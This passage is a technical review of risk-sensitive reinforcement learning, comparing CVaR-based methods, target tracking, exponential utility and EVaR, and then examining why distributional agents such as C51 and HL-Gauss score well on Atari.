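*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a narrower result than Theorem 2. For distortion risk measures other than the mean, repeatedly applying the rule does not generally lead to the best value. In the paper's example, an agent chooses twice in a row between a certain −5 and a gamble that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1.

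At CVaR 10%, the single gamble is worth −10, so the rule takes −5 in the second round. With that choice fixed, gambling in the first round gives a CVaR of −15, compared with −10 for taking −5 in both rounds, so the rule takes −5 twice. Gambling twice would give 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01, for a CVaR of (0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79. Zhou and colleagues report 7.9, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, which makes the rule's failure look much smaller than it is.

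Some of the gaps are smaller. Lim and Malik tested a chain of three decisions with normally distributed rewards and γ = 0.9. Each decision was between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a steadier one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The steadier action has the better CVaR at the last decision for levels below about 81%, but always choosing it is best over all three decisions only below about 65%. (Lim and Malik read 83% and 62.5% from their plots.) At 70%, following the rule means choosing the steadier action each time, which gives a total reward with a CVaR slightly below the best possible.

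| Example | Level | CVaR with the usual rule | Best CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and G, with the gamble at L | 50% | −5.5 | −4 |
| Lim and Malik, two chances to win 100 | 60% | 1 | 18.3 |
| Lim and Malik, three decisions | 70% | 1.86 | 1.93 (fixed sequence of actions) |
| Zhou and colleagues, two gambles | 10% | −10 | 79 |

Experiments with neural networks support the same conclusion, but they also involve ordinary training problems. Lim and Malik trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using simulated prices fitted to ten large US companies from 2005 to 2015. Their own method, which takes earlier rewards into account, had a better CVaR than the usual rule on both simulated prices and real prices from 2016 to 2019, and the gap was largest at low CVaR levels. However, they tested each policy on only ten real price histories, so its CVaR at the 20% level depends on two episodes,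 although they averaged the results over three policies for each of the ten stocks.

Lim and Malik trained three kinds of agent on the Atari game Asterix for 30 million steps, with three random seeds each. The agents that used the rule with CVaR at 25% did worse than risk-neutral agents in both the mean and the CVaR of the discounted return. The risk-averse IQN agents that scored well in Asterix had trained for longer, and Lim and Malik say more training might change their result.

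Zhou and colleagues compared IQN with an agent that bases its choices on the whole history. On a small grid, some squares always gave a reward of 20 and others gave 100 with probability 0.75. IQN settled on the squares with the guaranteed reward, while the history-based agent found a policy with a significantly higher CVaR. They also added random penalties to Mountain-Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The history-based agent did much better than IQN when the penalties were large and about as well when they were small. They attribute the gap to IQN's difficulty in completing the task at all. The objectives in this test included the mean, for which choosing state by state is correct, so the risk rule alone cannot explain the gap.

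### Risk aversion at every step as a goal

Someone responsible for all 1,600 trips would object to choosing b at G, because b makes the worst 800 worse on average. But a passenger who gets into the car at G might well disregard L, which the car has already avoided, and prefer b because it has the better CVaR from that point.

The disagreement arises because static CVaR is time-inconsistent. Moghimi and colleagues call an objective time-consistent if a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later decision. At the start, the best plan is to take a at G. If the agent recalculates CVaR at 50% on reaching G, it will switch to b, even though it has learned nothing new about either action.

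Nested risk, also called dynamic risk, avoids this by making risk aversion at each step the objective. The nested CVaR of an action is

D(x,a) = CVaR_α[R + γ × the best D at the next state X′]

This equation has a unique solution, and the policy that maximises D in every state is optimal for the nested objective from every state. Other risk measures can replace CVaR. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applies a measure based on a utility function to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and introduces a version of Q-learning to learn the resulting values.

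The usual rule with distributional agents does not optimise nested CVaR either. It uses CVaR only to choose between actions and then passes the full return distribution back to the previous state, whereas nested CVaR passes back the single number D. In a variant of Lim and Malik's example, the agent chooses at the start between a certain 1 and both chances to win 100. Under nested CVaR at 60%, the second chance is worth 0 and so is the first, so the agent takes the certain 1. Under the usual rule, the agent computes a CVaR of 18.3 from the combined distribution and gambles. This is the best static policy, but the usual rule fails to find the best static policy if the certain 1 is available only after the first gamble.

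Nested CVaR can be a sensible goal for a builder who distrusts the transition probabilities. It guards against an adversary who can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α at every step, while static CVaR limits the adversary to that factor over the whole episode. At α = 10%, two unlucky steps in a row can become up to 100 times as likely under nested CVaR, but only 10 times under static CVaR.

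The drawback is that nested CVaR depends on the number of steps. In the chain of 100 steps with a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000 at each, every step has a CVaR at 10% of −20, so the nested CVaR is −2,000, while the static CVaR is about −1,186. If an episode consists of 100 independent, normally distributed rewards of equal variance, nested CVaR is ten times as far below the mean as static CVaR. Splitting each step into two, with the same total variance, increases that distance by another 41%, so making a robot act more often also makes it more risk-averse.

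Nested CVaR is often too conservative, but it is not always a lower bound on static CVaR. In the original example with L and G, action b has a nested 50% CVaR of −4.5 from the start, which is better than its static CVaR of −5.5. Action a has a CVaR of −5 by both measures, so an agent that correctly optimises nested CVaR still chooses b, even though a has the better static CVaR.

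## Methods that do optimise the tail of the total return

To choose correctly at G, the agent needs to know which returns count as bad for the whole trip. Bäuerle and Ott showed in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011) that it is enough to track one extra number from the start.

### A target for the whole trip

Their method uses another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = the maximum over y of y − (1/α) E[(y − Z)₊]

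Here (y − Z)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below a target y, or 0 if it reaches the target. Raising y slightly increases the first term, but it also increases the shortfall on every trip that misses the target. The two effects balance when a share α of trips falls short. The best y is therefore the α-quantile, where the formula gives the average return over the worst share α of trips.

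Finding the policy with the best CVaR now means maximising over policies and over y, and two maximisations can go in either order. One can fix y, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall, and then compare different values of y. Expected shortfall is an ordinary expectation, so the agent can minimise it state by state, provided it keeps track of how much of the target remains. After a reward r, the remaining target is (y − r)/γ. The smallest expected shortfall W therefore satisfies

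W(x,y) = the minimum over actions of γ E[W(X′, (y − R)/γ)]

and at the end of an episode W equals y₊.

In the example with L and G, a quarter of trips go to L and receive a return of −10. At G, action a gives 0, while b gives −3 with probability 0.25 and 5 otherwise. The objective is again CVaR at 50%.

| Target y | Shortfall at L | Expected shortfall of a | Expected shortfall of b | Choice at G | y − 2 × overall expected shortfall |
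|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | Either | −6.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 | a | −5 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | Either | −6 |
| 3 | 13 | 3 | 1.5 | b | −5.75 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 2 | b | −5.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 7 | b | −10.5 |

The best target is 0, which leads the agent to choose a and gives the correct CVaR of −5. If L also offers the gamble between −12 and −4, the gamble's expected shortfall at y = 0 is 8, compared with 10 for the certain −10. The agent therefore takes the gamble, and the CVaR rises to −4, the best possible. With this one target the agent makes both choices correctly, which no single risk level could achieve.

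The choice at G can now depend on what happened earlier. If some trips lose 2 on the way to G and the original target is 0, the remaining target on those trips is 2, and b has the smaller expected shortfall (1.25 against 2). The agent also has to keep its original target, because recomputing it at G would give 5 and make the agent switch to b.

This approach adds a continuous state variable and requires a search over targets. The search can be difficult because there can be more than one peak, as in the last column of the table. A hill-climbing search that starts at y = 5 would stop there, with a CVaR of −5.5.

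### Learning a distribution for every target

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine this idea with distributional learning. They add a "stock" to the state, which for CVaR is the remaining target with its sign reversed, and store a return distribution for every combination of state, stock and action. The agent picks the action whose distribution of stock plus future return scores best on the chosen objective. They prove that this finds the best policy under the following conditions:

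- **Mixtures.** If one set of distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when the starting point is random.
- **Scaling.** With discounting, multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a ranking.
- **Continuity.** With discounting and no fixed end, the objective may change by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between two distributions.

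The conditions on mixtures and scaling are both necessary and sufficient when episodes have a fixed maximum length. It is not known whether the continuity condition is necessary, but Ávila Pires and colleagues show that objectives with jumps can fail. In their example, the agent can end the episode and receive a reward of 1, or wait and receive 0, and the objective is the probability of a positive return. Waiting one more step never lowers this probability, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting may wait forever and get nothing. A safety objective such as "maximise the probability of losing less than 50" has the same kind of jump.

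CVaR violates the mixture condition. Expected shortfall satisfies all three conditions, so the method minimises expected shortfall and then searches a grid of targets. Theorem 17 states that the final CVaR is within 4ε of the best if the grid spacing is ε and the expected shortfall is within ε of its minimum. This bound is missing a factor of 1/α. For example, if one route always returns 0 and another returns −1 on 1% of trips and 0 otherwise, their expected shortfalls differ by at most 0.01 for any target, but their CVaRs at 1% are 0 and −1. Getting CVaR at 1% to within 1 therefore requires expected shortfall to within about 0.01.

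For CVaR alone, the distribution is not strictly necessary, because the single number W(x,y) is enough to choose actions. With 100 possible targets and 200 quantiles, a table of distributions would hold 20,000 numbers per state and action, compared with 100 for a table of single values. Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that a suitable reward turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning on the augmented state. In discounted problems, this works for every objective that their distributional guarantee covers.

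The distribution does add flexibility, because one can evaluate a learned policy under another objective without retraining, for instance to compute its CVaR at several levels. In undiscounted problems with a fixed maximum length, it also allows some objectives that no expected utility can express, such as treating any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable. One deep agent of this kind extends QR-DQN by adding the stock as an input. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various requested scores, but this does not show that it can avoid rare losses.

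Errors in the learned tail affect all these agents. If the stored distribution omits a rare loss, choosing a different target cannot restore it.

### Reading the targets off the distribution

Moghimi and Ku use the learned distribution to avoid the grid search. They optimise spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, such as half the mean and half CVaR at 20%. Each level has its own target, so a search over all combinations quickly becomes impractical. Their algorithm, QR-SRM, instead repeats two steps:

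1. Take the return distribution from the start under the current policy, and use its quantiles at the required levels as targets.
2. Train a quantile agent to find the best policy for those targets, with the accumulated reward and the current discount γᵗ as extra inputs.

If the second step finds the best policy for its targets, the objective never falls from one round to the next. But Moghimi and Ku do not guarantee that the algorithm reaches the best possible value, and in the example with L and G it can get stuck below it. If the algorithm starts with the policy that maximises the mean, it chooses b. The 50% quantile of the total return is then 5, and b is again the best choice for a target of 5, so the algorithm stays at a CVaR of −5.5.

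QR-SRM starts by assuming that every return is 0, which here gives a target of 0 and leads to the correct choice. This result depends on the zero point of the rewards. The theorem assumes non-negative rewards, and if the builder adds 10 to every return to meet this assumption, the initial target corresponds to −10 in the original units. At that target neither action at G has any shortfall, so the tie-breaking rule decides which policy the algorithm settles on. Training from several starting targets reduces the risk of settling on the wrong policy but multiplies the computation.

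The distribution also shows the risk level the policy implicitly applies in each state. Moghimi and Ku calculate this level as the probability that the return from that state falls below the remaining target, plus part of the probability that it equals the target. For the best policy in the example, the level is 100% at L and one third at G, which matches the result of counting trips.

The experiments compared QR-SRM with three other agents on simulated trading and on a windy version of the game Lunar Lander. QR-CVaR tracks a single target, as in the method of Bäuerle and Ott, while QR-iCVaR applies the usual step-by-step rule. The table shows averages over training runs.

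| Agent and training objective | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR at 20% | Lander: mean | Lander: CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| QR-iCVaR, CVaR at 20% | 0.40 | −0.17 | 18.5 | −18.8 |
| QR-CVaR, CVaR at 20% | 0.64 | −0.27 | 11.9 | −19.1 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR at 20% | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| QR-SRM, mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| QR-SRM, half mean and half CVaR at 20% | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

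In trading, the usual rule had the best CVaR at 20%, but its lead was no larger than the variation between runs, and it had the lowest mean. At 50%, it did clearly worse than QR-SRM on the CVaR it was trained for (0.14 against 0.27). The theoretical flaw therefore mattered only at 50%.

In Lunar Lander, QR-SRM trained on CVaR at 20% had a worse CVaR at 20% than QR-SRM trained on the mean. The standard deviations between runs range from 4 to 32 for these CVaR figures, so the order could be due to chance. Moghimi and Ku suspect "blindness to success", a known problem in which an agent that optimises only the worst fifth of episodes fails to learn from the good ones. Giving the mean half of the weight in the objective produced the best CVaR in their table and requires no extra training.

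Lim and Malik used a compromise that tracks the remaining target when choosing actions but stores only one distribution per state and action. This saves memory, but the stored distribution mixes the results of following different targets, so it may be wrong for all of them.

### A decomposition that fails at any resolution

Several published algorithms use implicit risk levels to choose actions. This does not work in general, although the levels do explain a finished policy. The algorithms start from a correct formula in which an adversary distributes weight over the possible next states. The more weight a state gets relative to its probability, the higher the CVaR level at that state. The CVaR at the start is the lowest weighted average of the next states' CVaRs that the adversary can achieve.

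For a fixed policy this calculation is exact. In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned it into a planning method by making the risk level part of the state and choosing the best action for each level. Later papers, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles, adopted the method. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method can give the wrong value and policy no matter how finely the risk levels are divided.

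A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that half the time an agent reaches a state that always returns 0. Otherwise it must choose between a certain −1 and a gamble that returns −10 with probability 0.1 and 5 with probability 0.9. The objective is CVaR at 50%, the average return over the worst half of episodes. If the agent takes the certain −1, the worst half all return −1. If it gambles, 5% of all episodes return −10 and the rest of the worst half return 0, so the average is again −1. Randomising between the two also gives −1.

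The decomposition gives a value of −0.25, with the agent picking the certain −1 at risk levels below 25% and the gamble above that. The adversary's best response is to put a weight of 0.25 on the choice, where both actions have a CVaR of −1. In effect, the agent chooses after seeing the adversary's weights. A real agent has to commit first, and the adversary can then reduce the value of either action to −1, by putting all its weight on the certain −1 or a weight of 0.1 on the gamble. If the agent could avoid the whole situation for a certain −0.5, an agent using this method would reject that option and end up with −1.

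Hau and colleagues confirm that methods that track accumulated reward do not have this problem, because these methods combine two maximisations instead of a maximisation and a minimisation. A version based on risk levels does work for a single quantile, and Hau and colleagues give a correct algorithm for it.

### Exponential utility and what it can approximate

Exponential utility needs no target when returns are undiscounted. If the reward and the next state are independent, its Bellman equation is

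Q(x,a) = U(R) + (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × best Q at X′)]

where U(R) is the exponential utility of the immediate reward. For the shortcut with a toll of 1 and λ = −0.01, this gives −1 − 8.24 = −9.24.

The Q-learning update from the previous section is easier to understand if the agent stores Y = exp(λQ) instead of Q. With step size η it becomes

Y ← (1 − η)Y + η × exp(λr) × (lowest Y in the next state)

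The lowest Y corresponds to the best Q because λ is negative. For a fixed policy, the update is an ordinary running average, so sampled transitions give the correct value on average. The pseudocode of Marthe and colleagues looks up the next state in the current step's table, but it should use the next step's table, as their Bellman equation does. The main practical difficulty is that the numbers can become very large. At λ = −1, a loss of 1,000 gives e¹⁰⁰⁰, too large for standard floating-point numbers, so the code has to work with logarithms.

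Choosing λ also requires the correct formula for exponential utility. For a normally distributed return with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the exponential utility is μ + λσ²/2, but Marthe and colleagues omit the factor of 1/2 and print μ + λσ². Suppose σ is 10 and the builder wants exponential utility to match CVaR at 5%, which is about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. The correct λ is about −0.41, but the printed formula gives about −0.21, which would make the agent only half as risk-averse as intended.

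With discounting, λ must change over time. A return measured from step t is multiplied by γᵗ when discounted to the start, so the agent must use λγᵗ at that step. Marthe and colleagues print λγ⁻ᵗ instead, which is wrong if t counts steps from the start. The difference can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, where the agent chooses between two routes ten steps into an episode, the correct λ is about −0.0035, which makes the shortcut worth −5.92 and the long way −6. The printed formula gives a λ of about −0.029, which makes the shortcut worth −21.07, so the agent would take the long way.

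The agent therefore becomes less risk-averse as the episode continues. At γ = 0.99, λ halves about every 69 steps.

Exponential utility also gives access to another tail measure, entropic value at risk or EVaR. In the form that Hau and colleagues give, rewritten for negative λ, it is

EVaR_α(Z) = the supremum over λ < 0 of (exponential utility of Z at λ) − log(1/α)/|λ|

Optimising EVaR is also a maximisation over one number, λ, so a builder can find the best policy for each of several values of λ and keep the policy with the highest result. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level, because its adversary has all the options that CVaR's adversary has, and more. A policy with an acceptable EVaR therefore also has an acceptable CVaR.

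EVaR can be much lower than CVaR. For the toll-free shortcut at α = 10%, the best λ is about −0.05, where the exponential utility is −42.4 and the penalty is 46.1. This gives an EVaR of −88.5, compared with a CVaR of −50. An agent that optimises EVaR may therefore reject routes whose CVaR is acceptable. Hau and colleagues also show that an earlier method for EVaR based on risk levels gives wrong values even for a fixed policy.

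### Reward redistribution and general discounting

The original equation for W contains no immediate reward, so when episodes are finite, the agent gets its first useful signal only at the end. Muni and colleagues prove that when episodes never end, the equation's only bounded solution is 0 everywhere. An agent that starts with all values at 0 would therefore never learn anything.

Their remedy gives the agent a new reward at each step,

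r̃ = y₊ − (y − r)₊

which is the amount by which the actual reward r reduces the shortfall. With a remaining target of 0, a loss of 10 gives −10 at once, while a gain of 5 gives 0 because the agent has already reached the target. In the example with L and G, action b gives an average of −0.75 at this target and a gives 0, so ordinary Q-learning chooses a. Over a whole episode, the discounted new rewards add up to the starting target's y₊ minus the final shortfall, so the best policy does not change. The general reward formula of Ávila Pires and colleagues gives the same r̃ when one applies it to expected shortfall.

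With this reward, each round of updates shrinks the error by a factor of γ from any bounded starting values. Targets beyond ±r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value, behave like the nearest end of that range, so a finite grid is enough. If the grid spacing is Δ, the CVaR of the resulting policy is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

below the best possible. With r_max = 1 and α = 5%, keeping this below 1 takes about 3,600 grid points per state at γ = 0.9, but 396,000 at γ = 0.99. One can often use fewer, because rounding all targets one way gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding them the other way gives an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds shows whether the grid is fine enough. The proof assumes that rewards are never positive, which the builder can arrange by subtracting a constant.

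Each observed transition can update every target on the grid, since the next target follows directly from the reward. This takes more computation but no extra experience, and one training run yields policies for all CVaR levels. Muni and colleagues tested the method in a small gridworld with a penalty of 10 for each crater entered, using 5,000 targets and ten training runs. The agents entered fewer craters as α fell, and Q-learning's results closely matched those of exact planning except around α = 50% to 60%, where the best route changes. They have not tested the method with neural networks.

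Moghimi and colleagues extend the approach to any discounting scheme in which later rewards never count for more than earlier ones. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t), so the first step of delay halves its value while the tenth reduces it by an eleventh. The agent tracks the stock and the step number, and evaluates every choice by its effect on the total return measured from the start. This removes the scaling condition, so the method also covers discounted exponential utility and a mean-variance objective.

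Their guarantee requires a known, finite number of steps, and the agent needs a separate set of distributions for each step. For problems without an end, they propose following the risk-sensitive policy up to a planning horizon and then switching to a policy that maximises the mean return. They justify the switch for smooth utilities, because these are almost linear over the small remaining rewards.

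Discounting is acceptable if a late accident matters less than an early one. At γ = 0.99, a crash that loses 100 at step 500 lowers the return from the start by only about 0.66. If crashes matter equally whenever they happen, undiscounted returns over a fixed period are a better choice.

| Method | What it optimises | Extra state | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the whole trip, Bäuerle and Ott | Static CVaR | Remaining target | No signal until the end of an episode; the search over targets can stop at the wrong peak |
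| Distributional planning, Ávila Pires and colleagues | Expected utilities, and CVaR through a target | Stock | Objectives with jumps can fail without a fixed end |
| QR-SRM, Moghimi and Ku | Weighted averages of CVaRs | Accumulated reward and current discount | Can settle on a policy that is not the best |
| Decomposition by risk level, Chow and colleagues | Meant for static CVaR | Risk level | Wrong values and policies at any resolution |
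| Exponential utility | Exponential utility of the total return | None; step number with discounting | Very large numbers; risk aversion fades with discounting |
| Exponential utility at several λ | EVaR | Same as for exponential utility | Can be far more pessimistic than CVaR |
| Reward redistribution, Muni and colleagues | Static CVaR | Remaining target on a grid | Grid can become very large when γ is close to 1 |
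| General discounting, Moghimi and colleagues | CVaR, exponential utility and related measures | Stock and step number | Exact only for a known, finite number of steps |

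## Where the score gains of distributional agents come from

Distributional agents that pick the action with the highest mean use the learned distribution only to compute that mean, yet they have often scored higher than DQN. C51 did much better than DQN on many Atari games in 2017, and several later distributional agents improved on C51. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has learned the distribution well, because C51 differs from DQN in its output layer and loss function as well as in what it predicts, and any of these changes could raise the score.

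Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate these causes. They started with three explanations that Bellemare and colleagues had suggested for C51's results. A distribution might make the estimates less noisy, it might be an easier target for a network to fit, or it might act as a set of auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that help a network learn better internal features.

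### Identical samples, identical means

Lyle and colleagues compare a learner that estimates expected returns with one that estimates return distributions. Both start with the same means and receive the same transitions in the same order. If their means stay equal after every update, learning the distribution has not made the estimates of the mean any less noisy. Two agents that choose actions by these means would then also behave identically, provided they break ties the same way.

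Suppose both learners start at 0 for the toll-free shortcut and use a step size of 0.1. The first trip ends in a crash. The expected-value learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way to −100, which gives −10. The distribution learner moves a tenth of its probability to −100, so its mean is also −10. After an uneventful second trip, the expected-value learner's estimate is −9, and the distribution learner has a 9% probability of −100, so its mean is also −9.

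The paper proves this equality in several settings and gives counterexamples in others. The gradient methods in the table minimise the squared Cramér distance, which is the sum over the grid of the squared gaps between two cumulative probability curves.

| Setting | Do the means stay equal? |
|---|---|
| Exact updates, full distributions | Yes |
| Exact updates on a grid | Yes, if the grid covers every possible return |
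| Sampled updates, with or without a grid | Yes, under the same condition |
| Gradient steps on cumulative probabilities | Yes, with an evenly spaced grid and a matching step size |
| Gradient steps on individual probabilities | Not always |
| Cumulative probabilities as linear functions of features | Yes, if all predictions add up to 1 |
| Cumulative probabilities as nonlinear functions | Not always |

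These results apply only to categorical methods. The quantile method's projection can change the mean, so a quantile agent can differ from an expected-value agent even in the tabular setting.

The counterexample for individual probabilities uses a grid of 0, 1 and 2. The learner predicts each value with probability one third, while the target is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so both means are 1. A gradient step on the cumulative probabilities leaves the learner's mean unchanged. A step on the individual probabilities lowers only the middle one, from 0.333 to 0.233 at a step size of 0.3. The three probabilities then sum to 0.9, and the mean computed from them is also 0.9. Rescaling them to sum to 1 restores the mean in this symmetric example, but not in general.

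The nonlinear example uses a grid of −1, 0 and 1. The initial prediction again gives each value a probability of one third, and the target is 0 with certainty. Both means are 0, so an expected-value learner changes nothing. The distribution learner computes each cumulative probability by multiplying a weight by an input and passing the result through an S-shaped function. The input is 1 for the cumulative probability at −1 and 2 for the cumulative probability at 0. One gradient step therefore moves the cumulative probability at 0 nearly four times as far as the one at −1. The probabilities of −1, 0 and 1 become 31.7%, 41.2% and 27.1%, and the mean falls to about −0.05.

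This change is an error because the mean was already correct. The example proves only that a nonlinear network can make the two learners differ. Experiments are needed to determine whether the difference helps.

### Tests with and without neural networks

In a 12 × 12 gridworld with a separate entry for each state, Lyle and colleagues found that, as predicted, an agent that took gradient steps on cumulative probabilities performed identically to ordinary Q-learning when both used the same random seed. An agent that took gradient steps on individual probabilities did better than Q-learning on some seeds and worse on others. In a chain of three states, this second method led to poor routes more often as training went on, and some of the probabilities it predicted were negative.

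Lyle and colleagues next tested linear functions of fixed features on two standard control problems. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part pendulum above a certain height. The researchers described each state by Fourier features, which are waves of increasing frequency over the state variables. For CartPole, they tried sets of 15, 80, 255 and 624 features.

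They compared linear versions of DQN, C51 and S51, each with its own best step size. C51 turns its outputs into probabilities with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. It trains them with cross-entropy, a loss that is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the target ones. S51 has no softmax and minimises the squared Cramér distance.

With the largest feature set, DQN learned fastest on CartPole, and its lead was bigger on Acrobot. The version of S51 that took steps on individual probabilities did much worse than the others. According to the theory, the version that used cumulative probabilities should have matched DQN. Lyle and colleagues attribute the gap to that version's starting values, which did not add up to 1 as the proof requires. The distributional agents also needed more features. They did poorly at the second-smallest setting (80 features on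 CartPole), where DQN could already perform the tasks.

The ranking changed when a two-layer neural network learned the features. C51 generally did better than DQN during training, although both eventually reached the same level. S51 did worse, and on Acrobot it scored far below C51.

S51 also learns a return distribution, so the distribution cannot be the whole reason for C51's lead. Lyle and colleagues attributed the lead to the softmax, together with better learning in the network's earlier layers. But C51 and S51 also use different losses, and this experiment does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the softmax.

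### C51's loss without the return distribution

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, kept C51's output layer and cross-entropy loss but trained the network on the expected return. Their main method, HL-Gauss, comes from a 2018 paper on ordinary regression by Ehsan Imani and Martha White. It works as follows:

1. Compute DQN's usual target y, which is the reward plus γ times the highest mean at the next state.
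2. Centre a normal distribution with standard deviation σ on y.
3. Give each bin of a fixed grid the share of this normal distribution that falls inside it.
4. Train the network's softmax probabilities towards these shares with cross-entropy.
5. Choose actions by the mean of the predicted probabilities.

For a bin of width w centred on z, the share is

Φ((z + w/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((z − w/2 − y)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Farebrother and colleagues set σ to 0.75w by default, which spreads most of the probability over about six bins.

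The resulting histogram describes the randomness of a single step, even though it looks like a return distribution. The toll-free shortcut illustrates this with bins 10 wide, σ = 7.5 and correct means of −50 for the icy road and 0 for the dry one. On an icy trip, the target puts about 50% of the probability on −50, 23% each on −60 and −40, and nearly all the rest on −70 and −30. Over many trips, the network learns the average of its targets, which has 90% of the probability around 0 and 10% around −50.

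The histogram no longer shows the crash at −100, because the update passes back only the icy road's mean. Its 5% CVaR is about −55.5 instead of −100. The spread around −50 is also artificial, since it depends on σ. An HL-Gauss network is therefore unsuitable for estimating tails.

The published code divides each share by the total probability on the grid. If a target lies far outside the grid's range, this total rounds to 0 and the code divides by zero. Limiting the target to the grid first prevents this, but it hides large losses, as C51's clipping does.

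Farebrother and colleagues also tested Two-Hot, which divides the probability between the two grid points nearest to y. (Their printed formula swaps the two shares, which would give the farther point more.) Two-Hot projects a single value exactly as C51 does, but it passes back the next state's mean instead of the whole distribution.

### Results on Atari

The online experiment trained each agent on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames, with five runs per game. All agents used the Adam optimiser. According to earlier work that Farebrother and colleagues cite, Adam narrows the gap between DQN and distributional agents. The offline experiment used 17 games and a tenth of the data recorded from a DQN agent, with three runs per game.

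HL-Gauss had the best overall score in both experiments. Online, it beat squared error in about three quarters of the games, and in half of all games its score was at least 10% higher. C51 came second, ahead of squared error. Offline, the agent trained with squared error got worse as training continued, while HL-Gauss and C51 remained stable.

These scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. This makes comparisons less sensitive to a few extreme games or runs but discards the worst quarter of the results.

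An agent trained with HL-Gauss can exceed C51's score without passing return distributions from state to state. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a mean-maximising agent has learned the return distribution well. Cross-entropy alone does not explain HL-Gauss's score, because Two-Hot also uses cross-entropy and did worse than squared error in online RL.

C51 also did better than Two-Hot, so passing back the distribution helped in that comparison. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that Two-Hot does worse because, unlike C51 and HL-Gauss, it does not spread probability over neighbouring grid points. If they are right, the return distribution helps C51 partly by smoothing its training targets. This smoothing would not require the distribution to be accurate.

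Further experiments changed one part of the set-up at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Softmax output trained with squared error | No gain over ordinary squared error |
| HL-Gauss with several values of σ and 21 to 201 bins | A wide range of σ beat Two-Hot, and the best σ did not depend on the number of bins |
| Random noise added to offline rewards | Performance fell less with HL-Gauss than with squared error |
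| Sticky actions switched off | HL-Gauss and squared error did about equally well, and both beat C51 |
| Offline evaluation of a fixed policy | Most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared |
| A new linear layer trained on frozen features | Features from the cross-entropy networks worked better, with HL-Gauss best |

Given the first row, the softmax alone is unlikely to explain C51's lead over S51 in the earlier study. The loss seems to matter more.

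In the standard Atari test, sticky actions add randomness: with a probability of 25%, the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's choice. According to the caption of the relevant figure, HL-Gauss beats squared error only without sticky actions, but the text states the opposite. The text is probably right, because HL-Gauss scored highest in the main online experiment, which included sticky actions.

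In their noise experiment, Farebrother and colleagues added noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.1, 0.3 or 1 to the rewards. Because this noise was never negative, it also raised the average reward. At the highest setting, it adds an average of 0.5 per step, which can raise the return by as much as 50 at γ = 0.99. Returns that large would not fit on the grid from −10 to 10 that the paper lists for its Atari agents.

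The fixed-policy result suggests that moving targets cause much of the problem. In ordinary training, the policy keeps improving, so the network has to fit new and often larger returns. A test with photographs supports this explanation. Farebrother and colleagues trained networks to predict a number for each image and repeatedly raised all the numbers by 8. Networks trained with squared error became slower to fit the new values, while those trained with HL-Gauss or Two-Hot largely kept their ability to adapt.

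HL-Gauss keeps its advantage over squared error in large networks. On 63 variants of the game Asteroids, larger networks made the squared-error agent much worse but slightly improved the HL-Gauss agent. In simulated robot manipulation with a 60-million-parameter transformer, HL-Gauss reached 67% higher peak performance than squared error. In the word game Wordle, a language-model-style transformer with 125 million parameters guessed the word more often with HL-Gauss than with squared error.

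The Wordle and robot tests did not include C51, so they show the value of the loss but not whether a return distribution would have added anything. In one large experiment that compared HL-Gauss with C51, a single network of 80 million parameters learned 40 Atari games from recorded data. HL-Gauss scored about 45% above the best earlier result and clearly above C51, but each configuration was trained only once.

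### Better features through extra predictions

*The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a different explanation for the gains. As an agent's policy improves, its network has to represent a series of different value functions, each giving the expected return of every state and action. Features that fit only the current value function may be of little use for the next. Training the network to make extra predictions can prevent this overfitting, and the quantiles or probabilities that a distributional agent predicts might serve as those extra predictions.

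They tested the general idea by adding predictions to Double DQN. In one version, the network also predicted the returns of the agent's own recent policies. In another, it learned several copies of the value function at different speeds. Across 57 Atari games, the best versions roughly doubled both the mean and median score of the original agent.

The researchers saved each network every 2 million frames and measured how well its features could fit the value functions of earlier and later networks. Agents whose features fitted later value functions better generally reached higher scores. This is a correlation, and the paper acknowledges that an agent already doing well could produce both good features and later success.

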